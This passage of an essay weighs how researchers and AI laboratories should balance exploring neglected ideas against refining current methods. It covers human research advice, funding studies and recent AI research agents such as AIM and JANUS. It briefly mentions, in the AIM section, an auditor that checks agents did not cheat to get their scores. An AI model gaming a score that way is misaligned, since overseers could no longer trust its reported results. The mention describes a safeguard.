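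Their most useful reply is that a program can reward both. It could search for novelty first and then improve the most promising results in the ordinary way. It could also reward novelty only among results that meet some minimum standard, which would exclude many of the robots that wander outside the maze. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 and found that rewarding novelty alone produced a solution fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal produced more exact solutions.

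Later methods, called *quality diversity* algorithms, divide the possible behaviours into many cells and keep the best performer in each. A robot that hops competes only with other robots that hop, so the program can improve hopping even if walking works better. A laboratory could likewise judge a new learning method by its progress compared with similar methods, and not cancel it for scoring below a language model.

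### Advice from people who have done it

*You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, gives the most famous advice on choosing problems. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask the chemists there at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them, and they soon stopped welcoming him at the table.

Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a plausible way to attack it, however large its consequences. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or antigravity, and he thought this was right because nobody had a reasonable way to start. He said that most great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 problems they don't yet know how to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. Until then, they work on small problems, which he called "little acorns", and don't insist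 on starting with a large one.

This puts Hamming closer to Lehman and Stanley than his reputation suggests. His scientists have goals, but they wait for somebody to discover the stepping stone, which often comes from another field. By his definition, "build general intelligence" was not an important problem in 1986, and people who think something unknown is still missing might say it isn't one now.

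Following his advice requires a lot of information, because the researcher has to recognise a stepping stone. For this reason he recommended working with the office door open, and he spent Friday afternoons, about 10% of his time, thinking about where his field was going. He says much less about competitors. If a hundred well-prepared people have the same problem on their lists, they will all see the new idea in the same week and drop their other work to pursue it.

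In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, Alon (2009) asks researchers to plot their options by feasibility, measured by how long the project should take, and interest, meaning how much it would add to knowledge. They can cross out any problem that is both harder and less interesting than another. Given a one-year project with an interest of 3 out of 10, a two-year project with an interest of 2, and a three-year project with an interest of 8, they can cross out the two-year project because the one-year project is both quicker and more interesting.

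The choice between the remaining two depends on the researcher's career stage. Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, would give the one-year project to a new graduate student, who needs an early success. The head of a new laboratory might take on a much larger problem, if she can divide it into smaller projects for her students.

New members of his own laboratory are not allowed to commit to a problem in their first three months. That delay seems short, because by his account projects that look as if they will take months typically take years. The feasibility axis is also unreliable, since people systematically underestimate how long projects will take.

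To judge which problem interests you most, Alon suggests asking which you would choose if you were the only person on earth. This protects researchers from fashion and, if their tastes differ, spreads them across a field. Kitcher's chemists failed to spread out because they all chose the most promising method. But a researcher who imagines herself alone will also overlook other groups that are about to publish the same result.

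Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, distinguishes *idea-driven* work, in which a researcher reads a paper and thinks of a way to improve on it, from *goal-driven* work, in which she chooses a new ability that she wants an AI system to have and solves whatever problems arise on the way. People who do idea-driven work are often beaten to publication, because everyone reads the same papers and gets similar ideas from them. A specific goal leads to questions that others aren't asking.

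Schulman gives an example from the second half of his PhD, when he wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run from scratch. At the time, DeepMind had impressive results on Atari games with a method called Q-learning, and many researchers rushed to improve on them. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and judged it unsuitable for running, so he continued with a different family of methods. He reached his goal, and the work also led to PPO.

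This is a good example of a plan that succeeded, but it also supports Lehman and Stanley's argument. Few people now care about the running robot, while PPO became widely used for purposes Schulman was not pursuing. Similarly, in the first half of his PhD he worked on teaching a robot to tie knots, and the most influential result was a solution to a subproblem about planning movements. The goals were valuable largely because they led him to stepping stones he would not otherwise have looked for. It helped that he refused to use tricks that would work only for running.

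Schulman's advice depends on the goal being unusual. A researcher who sets out in 2026 to build an AI system that can do long programming tasks will be asking the same questions as thousands of other people, many of whom have far more computing power.

Sakana AI (2026) takes the worry about competitors furthest. In September it announced a Frontier Intelligence Group to work on long-term ideas outside the mainstream. One of the group's principles, quoted from elsewhere, is to work only on research "that wouldn't happen if you weren't doing it". Another is that greatness cannot be planned. Sakana's example is liquid crystals, which a botanist discovered while studying cholesterol in carrots.

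The rule about research that wouldn't otherwise happen is the only one of these that directly compares the world with and without the researcher's work. It is also the hardest to apply, because the researcher has to know what everyone else is going to do, including companies that keep their work private. The rule also doesn't account for whether the work is worth doing, and there may be a good reason why nobody else is doing it.

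Sakana's own projects fit the rule to different degrees. The group developed a new form of predictive coding, a method of training networks by local adjustments that is closer to what a brain could do, and reports that it works in networks of up to 1,000 layers. Few others would have done this work. The group also wrote software with Nvidia that runs sparse transformers faster on graphics chips. That may be very useful, but someone else would very likely have worked on making language models cheaper to run.

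### Does freedom produce better work?

All of these advisers were successful, so survivorship bias is a problem here too. Better evidence comes from a study of American biologists.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, chooses people rather than projects. It typically appoints them for five years, renews most of them at least once and lets them change direction at any time. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for another two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, pays for a specified project, typically for three years, and is much less forgiving at renewal if the work has failed.

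Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, the researchers compared these biologists with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average grant holders. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI biologists at the time of appointment.

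| | HHMI biologists compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than any of their work before the appointment | 35% more |

Azoulay and colleagues take the last row as a sign that HHMI's biologists made riskier bets. This reading is doubtful, since someone who publishes 39% more papers will publish about 39% more failures without taking more risk. The increase in highly cited papers is much harder to dismiss, because it is more than twice the increase in output.

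The subjects of the papers are better evidence of exploration. The HHMI biologists used newer keywords than the prize winners did, and their keywords changed more after the appointment. When they applied to NIH for extra money, it gave them worse scores than it gave the prize winners. The HHMI biologists may have proposed bolder work or put less effort into applications they didn't need.

The study can't fully separate the effect of freedom from the effects of other things that come with an HHMI appointment, such as more money, prestige and better students. It also can't show whether long grants, freedom to change course or detailed feedback matters most, because the researchers received all three together. And HHMI gives freedom to people who have already run a laboratory successfully, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if an AI company told every new employee to follow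 her curiosity.

Mario Capecchi's story shows how short grants can discourage risky research. In 1980 he asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. He has said that NIH would have stopped funding him if he had not had strong results by the time the grant ended. Other scientists presumably took similar risks and lost their laboratories.

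In a talk reported in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), Llion Jones recommended that large companies give a small subset of teams 5 to 10% freedom to do research without pressure. Hamming's Friday afternoons come to about the same share, and Schulman thinks it makes sense to spend a day a week on something completely different, though he admits he never tried it. None of them has tested these figures, and HHMI's biologists had much more freedom.

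### Exploring first and then concentrating

Researchers who are free to explore still have to decide when to stop. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, using the careers of 20,040 scientists, 4,337 film directors and 2,128 artists. A *hot streak* is a period in which someone produces much of their best work close together. For scientists, they measured the quality of the work by each paper's citations in its first ten years.

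One study of hot streaks in scientists' careers grouped each scientist's papers into topics, based on which papers cited the same earlier work, and measured how widely the scientist's work was spread across them. The scale runs from 0, for someone who stays on one topic, to 1, for someone who never returns to the same topic. The chemist John Fenn scored 0.55 before his hot streak, when he was working on many different problems, and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on electrospray ionisation, a way of preparing large molecules to be weighed. That work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2002.

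Fenn's career was typical in this respect. Liu and colleagues compared real careers with copies in which they moved the start of the hot streak to a random date. Scientists' work was more varied before a hot streak, and more focused during it, than the copies predicted. A hot streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin when a period of exploration gave way to a period of focus. It was less likely than the baseline to begin when exploration was not followed by focus, or when focus was not preceded by exploration. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among artists and directors.

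This effect is too modest to treat as a rule. If the baseline chance were 10%, an increase of 19.2% would raise it to about 12%. Success may also cause the focus, since a scientist who has just discovered something important will naturally spend the next few years on it. In that case, another scientist would gain nothing by deciding to focus on a mediocre idea.

The result does fit what Alon says about projects that go off course. He describes researchers who set out from question A towards answer B, get lost, and notice a new problem C in the results they already have. He advises them to pursue C if it is more interesting and more feasible than B. Schulman is more worried about researchers who switch problems too often. In his experience, researchers abandon promising ideas too early more often than they stay with bad ones too long, because a new idea looks attractive until they have worked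 on it long enough to discover its problems.

A research strategy that suits a scientist's career may not suit the field. In 2015 Andrey Rzhetsky and three colleagues modeled biomedical chemistry as a network of molecules and other entities, where a discovery is a new link between two of them. From millions of papers and patents spanning 30 years, they inferred that scientists mostly chose cautious projects around molecules already known to be important, and became more cautious over time. In their simulations, this strategy was an efficient way to begin exploring the network, and it suits people who need to publish steadily. But once a simulated field was mature, bolder choices led to new links much faster, especially if scientists also published their failures. The model starts with a known list of things to connect, so it can't represent the invention of something like the transformer.

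Moving to a bolder topic is also expensive. In a 2020 study of targeted NIH grants, the economist Kyle Myers estimated that it takes a substantial amount of money to persuade scientists to move even moderately far from their previous work. They have good reason to resist, because they lose the use of equipment, contacts and knowledge that took years to build up. A researcher who changes direction should therefore expect to produce very little for the first several months.

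### A researcher with three years

Suppose a researcher has funding from January 2027 to December 2029. She can join the many researchers working on better reinforcement learning for language models, or try to make a neglected method of training networks work at a useful size. For simplicity, assume a useful result in either direction would be worth the same to the field. The numbers below are invented.

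In the crowded direction, she has a 60% chance of getting a useful result. But so many groups are working on the same questions that, without her, someone else would get it four months later. On average, her three years of work bring a result forward by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 months. In the neglected direction, she has only a 10% chance, but without her the field would wait another five years, or 60 months. Her work would bring a result forward by an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 months.

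The neglected direction is better for the field and much worse for her, because she will probably have nothing to show for it. Setting a date to stop can fix most of this problem. Suppose she runs a test after one year that 80% of good ideas pass and 80% of bad ones fail. If the idea passes, its chance of success rises from 10% to 31%, and she continues. If it fails, the chance drops to about 3%, and she spends the last two years in the crowded direction, where she now has a 40% chance of a useful result.

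| Plan | Her chance of a useful result | Average time saved for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded direction for three years | 60% | 2.4 months |
| Neglected direction for three years | 10% | 6.0 months |
| Neglected direction, with a test after one year | 38% | 6.0 months |

The test nearly quadruples the researcher's chance of ending with something useful. On average, it has almost no effect on the field's progress, because she will sometimes give up on a good idea, and that loss cancels out what she achieves after switching.

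Under Sakana's rule, she would have chosen the neglected direction. That is right in this example, but it would be wrong if her chance of success there were below 4%. Only one in 200 of the neglected ideas in the invented table of earlier bets succeeded. At that rate, pursuing one for three years would save the field 0.3 months on average, so she should join the crowd. To choose the neglected direction, she needs what Hamming called an attack, a particular reason to think that her idea is much better than a typical neglected one. It could be a new kind of chip that suits the idea or a result from another field that removes an old obstacle.

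The answer also changes if somebody else would have had the same idea within two years instead of five, or if there is a 60% chance that other researchers would ignore her result. Talking to people in the area can give her some sense of how soon someone else would have the idea. She can reduce the risk of being ignored by choosing a result that others could use without adopting her whole approach.

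Her plan might have these dates:

- **31 March 2027.** She finishes reading and talking to people, as Alon's rule requires. She writes down what she expects to show by the end of the year, who else is working on it and what made earlier attempts fail. If she can't explain why her attempt should go differently, she picks another problem.
- **31 December 2027.** She uses small trials to see whether her method is catching up with the standard one as the models grow. If it isn't, she publishes the negative result and moves to the crowded direction.
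- **31 December 2028.** If she has continued, she should by now have a version that another group can run. If nobody else can get it to work, she spends the final year on the most useful by-product.

She can break the schedule for something like Alon's problem C if she gives the new problem its own stopping date. She shouldn't postpone a date because the method "nearly works", since she will probably feel that way on every date. It would help to have a colleague with no stake in the idea judge whether it passed.

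A laboratory can take risks that a single researcher can't. If it gives ten researchers ten independent neglected ideas, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, although nine of the ten will probably fail. It will have trouble finding ten volunteers if it promotes only those who succeed. One practical answer is to keep funding people for two years after dropping them, as HHMI does. An AI laboratory could do something similar by guaranteeing anyone who stops on schedule a place on one of its main projects.

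## Does the answer change if AI systems do the research?

The large laboratories are training language models to do research. If that works, a laboratory could put off choosing a route to general intelligence and leave the choice to its models. Even someone who doubts that language models will ever be generally intelligent would then have a reason to concentrate on them now.

### Letting the current route find the next

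The argument needs four premises:

- Systems of today's kind will become able to do AI research with little help, including deciding what to try.
- They will manage this before people find a new route unaided.
- Concentrating on the current route will bring that date forward by a useful amount.
- The systems will then search outside their own route, and not just propose better language models.

If all four hold, exploration and exploitation stop competing, because improving the best-looking option is also the quickest way to search the others.

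OpenAI's plans come close to this. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision to "further progress on deep learning and alignment". Language models are one kind of deep learning, so a system that only improved them would meet this aim without finding a new route to general intelligence.

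Concentrating on the main route may not save much time either. Suppose a laboratory's computation grows fourfold each year. If it moves a tenth of its computing to other routes, it will reach each level of computation on the main route about a month late. An automated researcher due in 16 months, roughly OpenAI's date, would arrive in 17, and people would have spent those 17 months exploring the alternatives. Waiting is better only if the automated researcher could repeat their exploration in under a month with the same tenth of the computing, which means working more than 17 times as fast as people do.

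AI systems could speed up research if coding and thinking are what slow it down. A speedup is much less likely if experiments are the bottleneck, because a training run takes just as long when a machine designed it. In that case, the AI systems would have to be far better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

### How much research AI does now

Most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

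*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not anyone can use the result. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) therefore overstates the figure by describing it as more than three days of research output.

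A November update, also called *Research acceleration*, gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a task on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate varies a great deal with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help (OpenAI's estimates) |
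|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so the models may have improved less than these numbers indicate. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments in August, but they had more computing power too, and nobody has made a controlled comparison.

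Little of this concerns the choice of direction, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. The pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. They said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

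Staff said that agents lack "research taste", though one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. These accounts rely on memory, and staff may be inclined to credit themselves with the ideas. Even so, the change between two models released about two months apart is the best sign in OpenAI's report that agents are starting to contribute more than labour.

Estimates of the overall effect differ widely. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they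 had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which describes METR's investigation, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether computing or ideas are now the limit.

Both estimates measure progress along the current route. They support the premise that language models can speed up work on language models, but they are not evidence that the models will find a different route.

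### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can handle research that has no fixed score to improve. They gave an agent the central question of each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The teams that had spent months on these questions then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

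One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for graphics chips.

The agents did all the engineering, which surprised Kirgis's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the persona paper a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, and both were confident. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model and then concluded that no such signal could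 work.

The agents had plenty of time to look further. The persona agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to evaluate three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and did not change direction in the remaining 110 hours. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and tested it on small, handpicked or artificial data. As a result, they rejected the best ideas first, based on weak experiments.

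Zollman's simulated scientists make a similar mistake when they abandon a good method after a run of bad luck. The agents had less excuse, because both had more than half of their model budget left at the end and could have run a better test. A separate AI reviewer also warned them by rejecting every draft, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find real data to work with, but otherwise failed in most of the same ways.

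Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. Some of the team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Stronger models have come out since, although METR's staff found none of the newer models' evaluation designs useful in the November tests described earlier. The failures are therefore some evidence that today's agents explore poorly, but only weak evidence about how agents will perform in 2028.

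### Making agents explore

If agents settle too early, their designers can build exploration into the software around them. A team mostly at Google Cloud did this with the Agentic Idea Manager, or AIM, which Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIM*. It keeps a written list of ideas separate from the code that tests them, and works in rounds:

1. A language model sorts all the ideas into clusters, each of which is a broad direction.
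2. It ranks the clusters, and the untested ideas within each one, using the scores so far, how little evidence there is and how new each idea is.
3. It assigns each of several parallel workers two choices, whether to explore or exploit among clusters, and whether to explore or exploit within the chosen cluster.
4. Each worker writes the code for one idea, runs it and improves it.
5. An auditor checks that the code really tested that idea and did not cheat to get its score.
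6. The model draws lessons from the results and adds new ideas, some of them refinements, combinations or repairs of old ones and some unrelated to anything tried before.
7. A planner decides how many workers to run in the next round.

In one of the team's examples, the task was to choose training data that would make a language model better at following instructions. By the third round, AIM had 33 ideas in four clusters.

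| Cluster, in AIM's order | Ideas | Tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the data by source and similar labels | 7 | 1 | 0.377 |
| Use simple rules, such as variety of words | 9 | 3 | 0.285 |
| Use the model's own measure of difficulty | 8 | 2 | 0.193 |
| Ask a language model to judge the examples | 9 | 2 | 0.137 |

AIM sent two workers to the top cluster. One had instructions to exploit and took the idea ranked first of six, a refinement of the current best. The refinement scored only 0.119. The other had instructions to explore and took the idea ranked fifth, which grouped the examples by topic. It scored 0.377, equal to the best score so far.

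This case is handpicked, but it shows why a fixed share of exploration can help when rankings are poor. The table also suggests that AIM can still give up on a cluster too soon. AIM ranked the last cluster lowest after testing two of its nine ideas, partly because of lessons from those failures.

AIM had the best average scores across ten programming and model-building tasks. It averaged 67.0% on five tasks about making software faster, against 65.4% for the next best system. On five longer tasks, it averaged 55.8% against 50.9%. But on the data-selection task it scored 61.8%, while a system that simply kept modifying its best program scored 82.7%. Choi and colleagues suspect that this task rewards refining one recipe more than trying different ones. When they removed AIM's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting, its score on one task fell from 90.5% to 89.2%. When they removed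 the sorting and ranking, it fell to 85.9%. Keeping an orderly list of past attempts seems to have helped more than the instruction to explore.

They also work out how many directions a search should try. Suppose there are $K$ directions, $G$ of them are nearly as good as the best, and nothing indicates which. To find a good one with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to try

$$C \geq \frac{K}{G}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

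If 50 directions in 1,000 are good, 46 random tries give at least a 90% chance of finding one, and 60 give 95%. An AI agent can spend an afternoon trying 46 ways to speed up a calculation, but nobody can try 46 routes to general intelligence. These odds also apply only to directions that are already on the list.

JANUS, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tries to judge ideas before running them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, have a language model compare proposals on three criteria: the expected improvement, how much the result would reveal about what to try next, and the value of the follow-up work it would open up. The priority of a proposal is

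$$\frac{g_1 + \beta g_2 + \gamma g_3}{1 + \beta + \gamma}$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are its scores on the three criteria, from 0 to 1, and the system adjusts $\beta$ and $\gamma$ according to recent progress and the remaining budget. Suppose a safe proposal scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and a strange one scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. With both weights at zero, the safe proposal wins by 0.9 to 0.4. With both at one, the strange proposal wins by 0.70 to 0.43. Much depends on how well the model predicts results, which models trained for that purpose already do better than experts in at least one narrow setting.

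AIM and JANUS both need a program that can score every attempt. Kirgis's agents had no such program, and no one comparing world models with language models has one.

### Do AI tools make research more alike?

An agent that explores well by itself could still narrow the field if every laboratory uses it. Qianyue Hao, James Evans and two colleagues looked for this effect among human scientists in a 2026 article covering about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5% as scientists adopted AI.

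The individual benefit partly reflects who takes up AI, since ambitious scientists with good data may do so first. The narrowing is small, and the vocabulary study described earlier found that most sciences other than computer science stayed as varied as before. Most of the work also predates research agents. But the incentive is familiar, since each scientist gains from doing what makes the field less varied.

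*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when such sameness does harm. In the main runs, 100 simulated scientists each have a research strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. How good each decision is depends on nine of the others, just as the best learning rate can depend on the choice of optimiser. Each scientist has the expertise to change ten of the decisions alone. In each round, she has a 10% chance of looking at her neighbours' strategies and copying the most successful one if it is better than her own. In the remaining rounds, she either tries changing one decision herself or asks an AI, which can advise on only half of the 20.

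The simplest AI advises everyone to copy that half from whoever is currently doing best. It reduced the variety of strategies by about 25% on average. The lost variety did no harm when the two halves of the problem were nearly separate and scientists used the AI moderately, because they were converging on a good strategy. When the halves depended heavily on each other, the AI gave little or no benefit, and frequent use made the final results worse.

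The AI also produced early gains that could later disappear. Scientists with little expertise kept a small benefit. Those who could change 15 of the decisions themselves often ended up worse off than they would have without the AI, because they settled on a strategy before finding the better ones they could have reached unaided.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Advice drawn at random from the top tenth of scientists helped only when the problem split neatly into parts. Advice tailored to each scientist's other decisions helped in many more conditions and, at low rates of use, kept as much variety as having no AI. It worked even better when scientists spent their own time on the half of the problem the AI couldn't handle. But the tailored AI always identifies the single change that would help most, which no real system does. A version that made mistakes performed slightly worse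 but followed the same pattern.

Choices in AI research often depend heavily on one another. A new architecture may need a different optimiser, different data and even different chips, so uniform advice is likely to be harmful. But the simulated AI only passes on the best current practice. An agent that can invent methods might do better, provided that its inventions aren't all similar.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue against having one model do all the inventing. A model asked to criticise its own work draws on the same training that produced any errors, so it will usually miss them. They want teams of differing AI systems, with some taking wild risks and others checking the evidence, and they expect such teams to avoid the friction that makes diverse human groups hard to run.

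Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI systems differ from one another. The easiest is to add randomness to one model's answers. Designers can also give copies of the model different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist. The deepest differences come from training models on different data or building them on different architectures, such as a transformer and a neurosymbolic system. Singer and Garzino Demo expect these models to make unrelated mistakes far more often than copies do.

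Their argument rests on studies and models of human groups, not on experiments with AI teams. The conclusions drawn from one of those models, Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, turned out to depend on errors. The point about copies doesn't need that model, though, and Kirgis's results suggest the problem may extend beyond copies. Two AI models from rival companies failed in nearly the same ways, so buying agents from two suppliers may add less variety than it appears to.

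### More trials, but from fewer minds

Parallel work is most useful when each trial takes few resources, and agents are reducing the time needed for part of each trial. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that testing an experimental tool used to take several days and now takes one.

When AI agents do the research, computing doesn't get cheaper in the same way as engineering. Suppose a trial of a new route costs $10 million, with $4 million for engineering and $6 million for computing. If agents cut the engineering cost by 90%, the trial costs $6.4 million, and a budget of $100 million pays for 15 trials instead of ten. If the trial instead needs $96 million of computing, the same saving lowers its cost from $100 million to $96.4 million, and the budget still pays for only one.

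Agents also use computing. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest-using 10% each used at least $23,000. When the company asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing, so they were more willing to lose colleagues than computing.

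Correlated failure also becomes a problem again when trials share a model. In the next table, every trial has a 5% chance of success overall. The people's trials are independent. Each AI model has a 50% chance of having a blind spot that makes all its trials fail. If it has no blind spot, each of its trials has a 10% chance of success. These figures are invented, like the costs.

| How the laboratory spends $100 million | Trials | Chance of at least one success |
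|---|---|---|
| Ten teams of people | 10 | 40% |
| Copies of one AI model | 15 | 40% |
| Half on people, half on one AI model | 12 | 43% |
| Two AI models with unrelated blind spots | 15 | 47% |

The shared blind spot cancels the whole benefit of five extra trials. Further savings on engineering wouldn't help much, because the chance can't rise above 50%.

The last two rows are probably optimistic. Both graders in Kirgis's experiment noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ideas, which is unsurprising because the models learned from what people wrote. People and models may therefore miss the same things. Also, no two of today's leading models differ as deeply as Singer and Garzino Demo recommend.

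That kind of difference requires somebody to build capable systems on other architectures before the automated researchers start work. A laboratory that spends everything on language models until 2028 will have only language models to do its automated research.
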